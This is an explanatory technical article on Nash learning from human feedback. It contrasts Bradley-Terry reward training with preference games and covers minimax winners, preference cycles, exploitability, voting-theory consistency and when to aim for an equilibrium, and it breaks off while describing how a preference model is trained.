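# Nash learning from human feedback and regularized preference games

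## From reward scores to a game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on expert answers, and finally adjust it using comparisons between pairs of responses. The usual method for this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts the comparisons into a numerical score and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Nash learning drops the score and treats training as a game between two players, each rewarded for giving the response people prefer. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time.

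In both approaches, a policy is a rule that gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy. It generates a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### Fitting a score and maximizing it

Each record in the data contains a prompt, the response an annotator preferred, and the response they rejected. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotator prefers a polite reply with an explanation to a dismissive one about having been busy. Developers ask for comparisons because absolute scores are hard to collect from annotators, as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

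To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r(x, y), and the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of log 9, about 2.2, gives the higher-scoring response a 90% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Developers then train a reward model, usually a second neural network, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The loss is small when winners score well above losers.

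The next step is to train the policy to score highly. A learned score is most trustworthy near the responses that trained it, so developers penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on expert answers. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

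It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref makes rare. If π uses a response to which π_ref gives no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. With a penalty strength τ > 0, the training objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and its exact solution is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π_r back in: the objective becomes τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π_r), which is largest when π equals π_r. The formula also shows what τ controls. A score advantage of τ log 2 doubles a response's odds against its competitor, relative to the reference policy.

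Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute for a language model, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, rearranges the formula for π_r and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Where a single score fails

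Any reward score ranks the responses to a prompt from best to worst. Suppose most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A score that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible even with a larger reward model or more data.

A Bradley-Terry score can still be fitted to such data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best-fitting score reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution of responses in the training data, but the rest of the pairwise pattern is lost. In an evenly balanced and evenly sampled cycle, every response wins half its comparisons on average, so all the scores are equal and the fitted model predicts a 50% win probability for every pair. With real, noisy data the scores will differ slightly, and a policy that maximizes them without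 a penalty will give the top-scoring response every time, even though its lead may be due to sampling error.

This can happen even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues use a version of the following example, in which three people each strictly rank three answers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
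| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer C to A. If we pick one of the three at random, the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A each hold with probability 2/3. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox.

Three responses are enough to study the problem because, if no pair of responses ties exactly, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members. Its last member beats its first, and its first beats its second. If the last member also beats the second, dropping the first leaves a shorter cycle. If the second beats the last, the first, second and last members form a cycle of three. Either way, the original cycle was not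 the shortest.

If each person's preferences are consistent, the cycle in a population's preferences can also be only so lopsided. One person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would make their preferences circular. Averaged over a population, the three probabilities can therefore sum to at most 2, so if they are equal, each is at most 2/3. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* sets out this bound for choice models in economics, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies an equivalent one to choices by language models. How often cycles occur in real comparison data is an empirical question.

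### The preference game

The alternative is to model the comparison itself. A preference model is a function P(y ≻ y′ | x) that takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. In practice, it is another neural network trained on the same comparisons. The function only has to satisfy P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, which makes every response tie with itself but still allows cycles of preference.

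The definition extends from responses to policies. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that π beats π′ when each policy samples a response to the same random prompt. The preference game then has two players. Each picks a policy, one receives P(π ≻ π′) and the other receives P(π′ ≻ π), which is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always sum to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. (Training usually adds a KL penalty on both players to this bare game.) The solution of interest is the policy with the best worst case:

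π⋆ = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

This policy is the minimax winner. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

The central guarantee is that π⋆ wins at least half the time against every other policy. To prove this, let v = max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′) be the payoff that the first player can secure by choosing first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the order of choice makes no difference in a game of this kind, so v also equals min_π′ max_π P(π ≻ π′). Since the game is symmetric, P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), and the second expression becomes 1 − max_π′ min_π P(π′ ≻ π). The max-min term is the definition of v with the players' names exchanged, so v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because it ties against a copy of itself.

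The theorem requires that the players can randomize. If each player had to commit to a single response, the guarantee would fail whenever every response loses to some other, as when A, B and C are the only options and form a cycle. The guarantee is also an average over sampled responses and annotators, so a policy can satisfy it while leaving a minority unhappy every time. When the comparisons come from a learned preference model, the guarantee holds for the model's predicted preferences, and it extends to people's actual preferences only as far as those predictions are accurate.

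If one response beats all the others, the minimax winner always gives that response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, this is the response with the highest score, and the game has the same solution as unpenalized reward maximization over all policies. The minimax winner need not be unique. For example, if there are only two responses and each is preferred half the time, every mixture of them is a minimax winner. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, incorrectly describe the minimax winner as unique in general.

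### A game with three answers

In a small example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.75. The table gives the probability that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Consider a policy that gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Reading down the columns, its chance of winning is

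- 0.5 + 0.25(c − b) against A,
- 0.5 + 0.25(a − c) against B,
- 0.5 + 0.25(b − a) against C.

A minimax winner needs all three to be at least one half, which requires c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. These conditions hold together only when a = b = c = 1/3. The uniform policy is therefore the unique minimax winner, and it wins exactly half the time against any policy. A policy that always gives the same answer can lose 75% of the time, as A does against C, B against A, and C against B.

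The game is a stylized example. Its three probabilities sum to 2.25, but the sum can't exceed 2 in a population where each person ranks the options consistently. A learned preference model could still produce these probabilities, because its training doesn't enforce that limit. So could people whose individual choices are circular.

### Where the idea came from

The minimax winner is much older than language models. In voting theory, where candidates correspond to responses and voters to annotators, it is called a maximal lottery, which is a random choice among candidates that no other random choice beats by majority. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed it and studied it in more detail in 1984. Linear programming finds it efficiently when the number of candidates is modest.

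It reached machine learning through the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. A typical application is a search engine that interleaves two rankings and records which one's results users click. Most earlier work had assumed that some action beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption and proposed what they called the von Neumann winner, deriving its guarantee from the symmetry of the game as above. They also objected to the simpler rules of choosing the action that beats the most others or the one that does best against a random opponent, because adding identical copies of an action can change the result under either rule. The von Neumann winner avoids this problem, which is useful when a large set of policies may contain many duplicates.

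Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in December 2023 and gave the method its name. They also introduced an algorithm, Nash-MD, and tested it on text summarization. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) followed a month later with *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used the voting theorists' term "minimax winner". They tested their method on simulated control tasks, but their main contribution was to show that training needs only one policy. Two copies of a policy that start out identical in a symmetric game face the same losses, so they make the same updates and stay identical. A single policy can therefore play against itself, and its reward for a response is the share of its own other responses that the response beats. This avoids the instability of training two networks against each other and the memory needed to hold both.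 The symmetric game remains the standard formulation in recent work such as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026).

### Exploitability and two kinds of convergence

Training only ever approximates the minimax winner, so researchers need a measure of how close a policy has come. Exploitability is the shortfall from one half against the strongest opponent:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

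Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a minimax winner. A policy with exploitability 0.05 has some opponent that beats it 55% of the time. In the three-answer game, the uniform policy has exploitability 0, and a policy that always gives the same answer has 0.25. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for the penalized game. Zhou and colleagues use the duality gap, which is the highest payoff any opponent can get against π minus the lowest payoff π can get. In a symmetric game these two payoffs sum to one, so the gap is twice the exploitability. Dudík and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which also doubles the figure.

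An algorithm produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, π_T. A proof of convergence may show that the newest policy π_T approaches an equilibrium (last-iterate convergence), or only that the average (π_1 + … + π_T)/T does (average-iterate convergence).

The latest policy can be as exploitable as the game allows even when the average policy is at equilibrium. Suppose that in the three-answer game each new policy is the best reply to the previous one. Starting from A, the sequence runs C, B, A and then repeats. Every policy has exploitability 0.25, the worst possible value in this game, but the average after every third step is exactly uniform, with exploitability 0. Gentler algorithms can behave similarly. Wang and colleagues give the example of plain mirror descent, which shifts probability toward responses with high payoff while keeping the new policy near the old one. Its policies circle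 the equilibrium of the unpenalized game without settling there. The guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove for self-play also applies to the average policy.

Averaging past policies is easy when each one is a small table of probabilities, but it is a serious obstacle for language models. To sample from the average, a developer would pick one past model at random and have it write the entire response, so every past model has to be stored. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so storing the models from 1,000 updates would take 16 terabytes. A KL penalty also requires the probability that the average policy assigns to a given response, and computing it takes a pass through every stored model. Averaging the networks' parameters generally gives a different policy, because output probabilities are not a linear function of parameters. Swamy and colleagues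 can represent the average as a single policy because they assume a convex policy class, meaning that any mixture of policies in the class is also in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally satisfy this assumption.

Last-iterate convergence avoids the problem because only the final model needs to be kept. Munos and colleagues proved that Nash-MD converges in this way, but their proof is for the game with the KL penalty, whose equilibrium can differ from the minimax winner.

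## Deciding whether to aim for an equilibrium

Training against an opponent takes more work than training on a score. The policy has to write several responses to each prompt, a preference model has to compare them in pairs, and a game is harder to solve than a maximization problem. The extra work is worthwhile only if a policy trained on a score would lose to some rival by a meaningful margin. This can happen because people's preferences contain cycles, which is the case researchers have mostly measured, or because the fitted score ranks the wrong response first even when there are no cycles.

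### Counting cycles

The usual test for circular preferences takes three responses to one prompt and compares all three pairs. The triad is circular if each response wins once. Two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a judge who picks each winner at random produces 25% circular triads. A rate of 12% is about half of that, so it is less low than it sounds.

For larger sets there is a shortcut. Every triad that isn't circular contains exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with s wins plays that part in s(s − 1)/2 triads. With n responses, the number of circular triads is therefore

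T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ_i s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, divide T by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1 to get a coefficient of consistency between 0 and 1. Suppose five responses win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons. Then T = 10 − 9 = 1, because the first response beats everything, the last loses to everything, and the three in the middle form a cycle. The largest possible T for five responses is 5, so the coefficient is 0.8. This cycle doesn't affect training, since the minimax winner always gives the first response. Only cycles among the best responses are a reason to aim for an equilibrium, and T doesn't distinguish them from other cycles.

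Most of the available rates are for model judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses. Developers often use them in place of annotators. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, ran the triad test on three judges, using their collection of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare every pair in sets of four responses and counted the sets that contained a cycle. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, took seven models' answers to each question and counted the answers that belonged to a group connected by cycles or ties.

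| Study | Judge | What the percentage counts | Rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | circular triads | 4.7% | 25% |
| | Llama-4-Scout | circular triads | 12.2% | 25% |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | circular triads | 15.3% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | sets of four with a cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | sets of four with a cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |
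| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | answers in a connected group | 68.0% | nearly 100% |

These percentages measure different things. A set of four responses contains four triads, and if the set has a cycle and no ties, one or two of those triads are circular. The 5.0% for GPT-5.2 thus corresponds to between 1.25% and 2.5% of triads. The 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is high mainly because of ties. Yu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three fall into one connected group even though the preferences aren't circular. A judge that can't detect small differences will often produce this pattern.

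The triad rates from Jahan and colleagues may also be too high. When B beats both A and C, the result of A against C can't create a cycle, and they class such a triad as not testable. If they left these triads out of the total, as their description suggests, they removed only consistent ones. For a mostly consistent judge, B is the best of the three about a third of the time, so the reported rates would be about one and a half times the true ones. They don't report how many triads the rates are based on, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the judges is due to chance. All three judges are also older models, from 2024 and 2025.

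The measured rate of preference cycles also depends on which responses are compared. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges' preferences formed cycles more often when the items were close in quality. Late in training, a policy's responses to a prompt tend to be close in quality, so a rate measured on a mix of strong and weak models probably understates the rate during training.

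Some preference cycles come from how developers read a judge's verdict. A model judge assigns a probability to every possible verdict, and most pipelines keep only the most likely one, which turns a 51% preference into a win. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with averaging over the judge's probabilities and found that averaging agreed better with human labels in 92 of 120 cases. For pairwise judgments, they also averaged over both orders of presentation. Neither step rules out cycles, but three responses whose averaged pairwise preferences are all near 50% are closer to a three-way tie than to a cycle.

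Cycles between whole models are even weaker evidence. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine responses in strict order from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One policy picks 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Preferences between the individual responses don't cycle, and a policy that always gives response 9 beats all three. Some of the cycles researchers see among trained models could arise this way.

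### What human data can show

Common datasets are poorly suited to measuring how often human annotators' preferences form cycles. The triad test needs three responses to the same prompt and a judgment on each pair. The human labels in AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues use, cover about 650 questions with only two responses each. Much of LFQA-HP-1M comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. These labels can't form a cycle, even if the readers' preferences do, because they follow the order of the scores.

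There is evidence from outside language modeling that human preferences can cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* cites a 2001 study that found cyclic preferences in real-world data. Munos and colleagues point to a debate about whether an individual's preferences cycle, which goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky's work in 1969. Annotators of model responses do disagree with each other, and Yu and colleagues put agreement between AlpacaEval's annotators at 65.7%. Disagreement at that level makes cycles possible but doesn't show that they occur. The rates for model judges don't show it either, because a model may cycle for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

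### Noise or disagreement

A cycle in single judgments can arise by chance. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds multiply, so A beats C 69% of the time. If a different annotator judges each pair, the chance of "A over B, B over C, C over A" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, also 11%. About 22% of these sets of three judgments therefore form a cycle, even though the majority preferences don't. In the Condorcet example, where the majority preferences do cycle and each majority is two thirds, the figure is 33%, which is not much higher.

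The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry, both directions are always equally likely because the score differences around the loop sum to zero. In the Condorcet example, 30% of triads cycle one way and 4% the other. If repeated judgments on the same triad cycle much more often in one direction, that therefore rules out Bradley-Terry. Proving a majority cycle takes more evidence, because all three win rates around the loop must be reliably above one half. Placing a win rate two standard errors from one half takes about 1/g² judgments, where g is the win rate's distance from one half. A win rate of two thirds needs 36 judgments per pair, and a win rate of 55% needs 400.

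Liu and colleagues assume that cycles in the judgments are noise and filter them out. Their method searches for an ordering of the responses that contradicts as few judgments as possible, discards the ones it contradicts, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9. Training on chess-style ratings, which smooth over cycles without removing any judgments, gave 52.0. Each score has an uncertainty of 1.1, so the result is consistent with cycles being noise but is only weak evidence for it.

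Yu and colleagues filtered out about a fifth of the data used to train a judge. The share of answers in connected groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while removing a random fifth had little effect on that share. Agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A larger rise might have been expected if most of the discarded judgments were errors, but annotators agree with each other only two thirds of the time, which limits how far agreement could rise.

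Pokharel and colleagues varied the number of items, n, to test whether circular triads come from noise or something else. They prove that in a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share of circular triads falls roughly as 1/n², because most pairs end up far apart in quality as n grows. When they had three small models rank people seeking housing and emergency patients, the share stayed about constant. This result can't distinguish Bradley-Terry noise from other causes, because they made the smaller sets by sampling at random from the larger ones. A random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever causes them.

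Their other, more useful finding here is that a judge's freedom from cycles is separate from the stability of its rankings from run to run. Llama had the fewest cycles on every dataset, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings and usually had the most cycles. A cycle that recurs in every run isn't random error, but it may be a fixed bias of the judge.

Real disagreement can produce majority cycles even when each person ranks the responses consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* reports a simulation that drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a majority cycle. The paper also proves that if three or more annotators rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. For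 example, three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triads, so three annotators ranking them at random will produce between six and seven cyclic triads on average.

Random rankings are unrealistic, so the paper extends the theorem to the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λ_i. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses by repeating this step. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle again approaches one exponentially fast, but the constants now depend on the size of the panel.

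The theorem shows that a handful of labels per pair will contain cycles, even in the Luce model, where a reward score describes the population perfectly. In that model an annotator ranks i above j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with score log λ_i, so the population as a whole has no majority cycle. The cycles come from the small panel, whose majority often differs from the population's.

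Real cycles require something that Bradley-Terry leaves out, such as groups of people who judge by different standards, or even one person with several criteria. If the three rows of the Condorcet table stood for accuracy, clarity and brevity, an annotator who chose whichever answer was better on two of the three would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making any mistake. A filter would throw away one of these judgments. Recent model judges have low cycle rates, so noise is the more likely explanation for most of their cycles. For people, telling noise from real cycles would require repeated judgments on the same triads.

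### When the score misses the favorite

Ranking answers by a score can lead to a bad choice even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with five annotators. Two rank the answers y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them y3, y1, y2. A majority of 60% prefers y3 to each alternative, so the minimax winner is a policy that always gives y3. But all five annotators prefer y1 to y2, and two prefer y1 to y3, so y1 has an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for y3. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by average win rate, which puts y1 first.

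The outcome also depends on how often each response appears in the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, y1 outscores y3 if y2 makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and y3 outscores y1 if y2 makes up less. The frequency of y2 therefore determines which answer the policy learns to give, even though nobody in the example ranks y2 first. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever Bradley-Terry can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the sampling distribution. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with enough data it largely avoids this problem.

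### A population of three types

The best-known argument for the equilibrium, from the same paper by Munos and colleagues, concerns stability. The population has three types of people, each with one firm preference and no preference between the other pairs. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. People with no preference split evenly, so

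- y2 beats y1 with probability 2/3 − ε/2,
- y1 beats y3 with probability 2/3 + ε/4,
- y3 beats y2 with probability 2/3 + ε/4.

If the answers appear equally often in the training data, the average win rates are 1/2 + ε/4 for y1, 1/2 − ε/4 for y2 and 1/2 for y3. Maximizing the fitted score always gives y1 if ε is positive and y2 if ε is negative.

In a three-way cycle, the minimax winner gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. Here the margin over one half is 1/6 − ε/2 between y2 and y1, and 1/6 + ε/4 for each of the other two pairs. The three margins sum to 1/2, so y1 and y2 each get probability 1/3 + ε/2 and y3 gets 1/3 − ε.

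| | Share of type 1 | Answer with the top score | Minimax winner (y1, y2, y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 32.3% | y1 | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| ε = −0.01 | 34.3% | y2 | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

A shift of two percentage points in the population changes which answer scores highest but hardly moves the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium better fits the diversity of preferences. However, it doesn't represent types in proportion to their share of the population. When type 1 shrinks, y2, the only answer type 1 ever favors, gains probability, while y3, about which type 1 has no opinion, loses it.

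The comparison also makes the game look better than it should, because it leaves out the KL penalty that developers use with a score. For ε = 0.01, the fitted scores of y1 and y2 differ by only about 0.02. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, the reward-trained policy gives y1 only 1.22 times the probability of y2. The ratio grows to 7.4 at τ = 0.01, and the full jump appears only as τ goes to zero. The minimax winner can also jump. With only two answers, it switches completely from the first to the second if support for the first drops from 51% to 49%.

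### Condorcet and Smith consistency

Voting theory offers more general standards. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives that response when one exists. Often there is no Condorcet winner, so a second standard uses the Smith set, the smallest nonempty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from this set. The Smith set contains only the undefeated response in the earlier set of five, and all three responses in a three-way cycle.

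The minimax winner meets both standards when no two responses tie exactly. If it gave some probability to responses outside the Smith set and some to responses inside, an opponent could copy the policy, drop the outside responses and rescale the rest. The copy would tie on average with the part inside the set and beat the part outside, so the minimax winner would win less than half the time. This is impossible because a minimax winner wins at least half the time against any opponent. If all its probability were outside the Smith set, any member of the set would beat it.

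Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much of this depends on using the win probability as the payoff. They replace P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for an arbitrary function Ψ and find the exact conditions for each property. Every property requires Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for all t below 1/2, so that losing a majority always gives a lower payoff than tying. The table lists each property's remaining condition, for t above 1/2, with simple payoffs that satisfy it. The last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

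| Property | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistent | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) | √t |
| Condorcet consistent, and randomizes when there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) | t² |
| Smith consistent | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) | t, or log(t/(1 − t)) |

The log-odds payoff in the last row connects the game to ordinary reward training. If Bradley-Terry holds, log(P/(1 − P)) is the difference between two scores, and each player does best by maximizing its own score. This payoff guarantees Smith consistency even if Bradley-Terry fails.

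These conditions allow for some errors in the preference model, because a distorted estimate acts much like a different Ψ. For Condorcet consistency, the model only has to get the majority right in every pair and give one half when it compares a response with itself. Smith consistency also requires the probabilities for the two orders of a pair to sum to one, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. The tolerance helps least for pairs near 50%, where a small error can reverse the majority.

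### When a majority favorite exists

Condorcet consistency can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of people prefer A to B and those are the only options, the minimax winner always gives A, and the other 49% never see their choice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, the unpenalized game has a single-response solution exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise every solution mixes at least three responses, though some members of the Smith set may still get no probability.

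The same paper shows that, in the Luce model with m annotators and bounded weights, the probability that a majority favorite exists shrinks with the number of responses n as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This rate is 1/√n for three annotators and close to 1/n for large panels. As with cycles, the result applies to the panel, not necessarily to the population. A population that follows the Luce model has a majority favorite if one response has the largest weight, so if an equilibrium mixes because the panel is small, the mixing reflects sampling error.

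A developer might want the policy to reflect the spread of opinion instead. Under Bradley-Terry, the preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). If people prefer one of two answers by 51% to 49%, the policy gives that answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. Shi and colleagues prove that no game with a smooth payoff Ψ can have this policy as its unique solution in general. They also consider a broader class of payoffs, in which the diagonal entries are a fixed constant and the other entries are a smooth function f of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. They show that no single f works for every target and any number of responses.

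The proof uses the fact that, if the target policy is the unique solution and gives every response some probability, it must earn the same payoff against every opposing response. Moving a little probability from one response to another creates a new target, for which the payoffs must also be equal. No single f can satisfy all these requirements. A payoff that depends on the number of possible responses does work, but for a language model that number is extremely large and unknown.

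The theorem applies to the game without a penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, penalized reward training gives exactly the preference-matching policy. The penalized game with the log-odds payoff has the same solution when Bradley-Terry holds. If the aim is to reflect the spread of opinion, the penalty is necessary.

### Strength of preference

A win counts the same whether the annotator preferred the response slightly or strongly. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the game favors A. A score fitted to the same comparisons also favors A, since the data record only which response won. The resulting loss of average welfare, called distortion, depends on the regularization penalty.

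Even so, the average score and the win rate can favor different policies when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy can use the first two only in a ratio of two to one. Mixing those two gives an average score of 0.73, while always giving the third gives 0.69. Yet the third wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixture, because the mixture gives its one excellent response only a third of the time. A KL penalty acts as a soft constraint of this kind, so penalized reward training and the penalized game can favor different policies even when the preferences contain no cycles. Collecting ratings of how much better a response is would measure strength of preference directly.

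### Letting one player move first

In the Stackelberg version of the game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. If the follower sees only the leader's policy, the leader's best policy is still the minimax winner, because it already has the highest worst-case win rate. If the follower sees the leader's actual response before writing its own, randomizing no longer protects the leader, who does best with a response y that maximizes min_y′ P(y ≻ y′). In the three-answer game with win rates of 75%, the follower then wins 75% of the time whatever the leader chooses.

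In this version, the leader can settle on one response, and the follower learns to improve a given draft, which is useful in itself. The leader also gives the majority favorite whenever there is one. But this version loses Smith consistency. Take the Condorcet population, in which A, B and C beat each other in a cycle, each win with two thirds of the vote, and add an answer D that 49% of each group rank first and 51% rank last. The worst win rate is one third for A, B and C, and 49% for D. The leader therefore chooses D, although a majority prefers each of the other answers to it. The minimax winner of the ordinary game never gives D.

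### A rule for deciding

The most direct test is to measure how badly the highest-scoring response can lose to another response. This detects both cycles among the top responses and cases where the score ranks the wrong response first, and it isn't affected by cycles that don't change the choice.

1. For about 500 typical prompts, sample eight or so responses each from the reference policy, and let the reward model pick its favorite.
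2. Have a pairwise judge, asked in both orders, pick the rival from the same pool that is most likely to beat that favorite.
3. Have annotators whose labels played no part in training either model compare the two. Reusing old labels would count a rival's lucky wins as real ones.
4. Subtract the favorite's average win rate from one half.

With one judgment per prompt, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the shortfall is below 4.5 points, there is no clear case for using a game, and a developer can stay with the score. The judge won't always find the strongest rival, so it is worth repeating the test with a better judge before relying on a result near 4.5 points.

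If the shortfall is larger, it helps to collect repeated judgments on the prompts where the favorite lost. If one response beats all the others, the score has failed to rank a majority favorite first. Sampling the training pairs more evenly may fix that at less cost than solving a game, and if it doesn't, solving the game will. If no response beats all the others and the majorities hold up on repetition, no score can represent them, and an equilibrium is the right target. If the majorities don't hold up, the money is better spent on more labels. A developer who wants answers distributed in proportion to people's opinions should use a penalized method whatever the shortfall, and one who cares about strength of preference needs ratings.

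## Building the game: preference model, reference policy and penalty

A developer aiming for an equilibrium needs a preference model to supply the payoffs, a reference policy, and a penalty for moving away from that policy. The preference model needs the most care, because any guarantee about the equilibrium holds only for the preferences the model predicts.

### A model that reads both responses

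In the most direct design, a language model reads the prompt and both responses together. Munos and colleagues began with an instruction telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it was an expert summary rater and should output 1 or 2 to pick the better of two summaries. They read off the logit of one fixed token (the raw number that a language model computes for a possible next token before converting it into a probability) and applied σ to it, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They then fine-tuned the model on 92,820 human comparisons by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

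L(θ) = −E[log P_θ(y_w ≻ y_l | x)],

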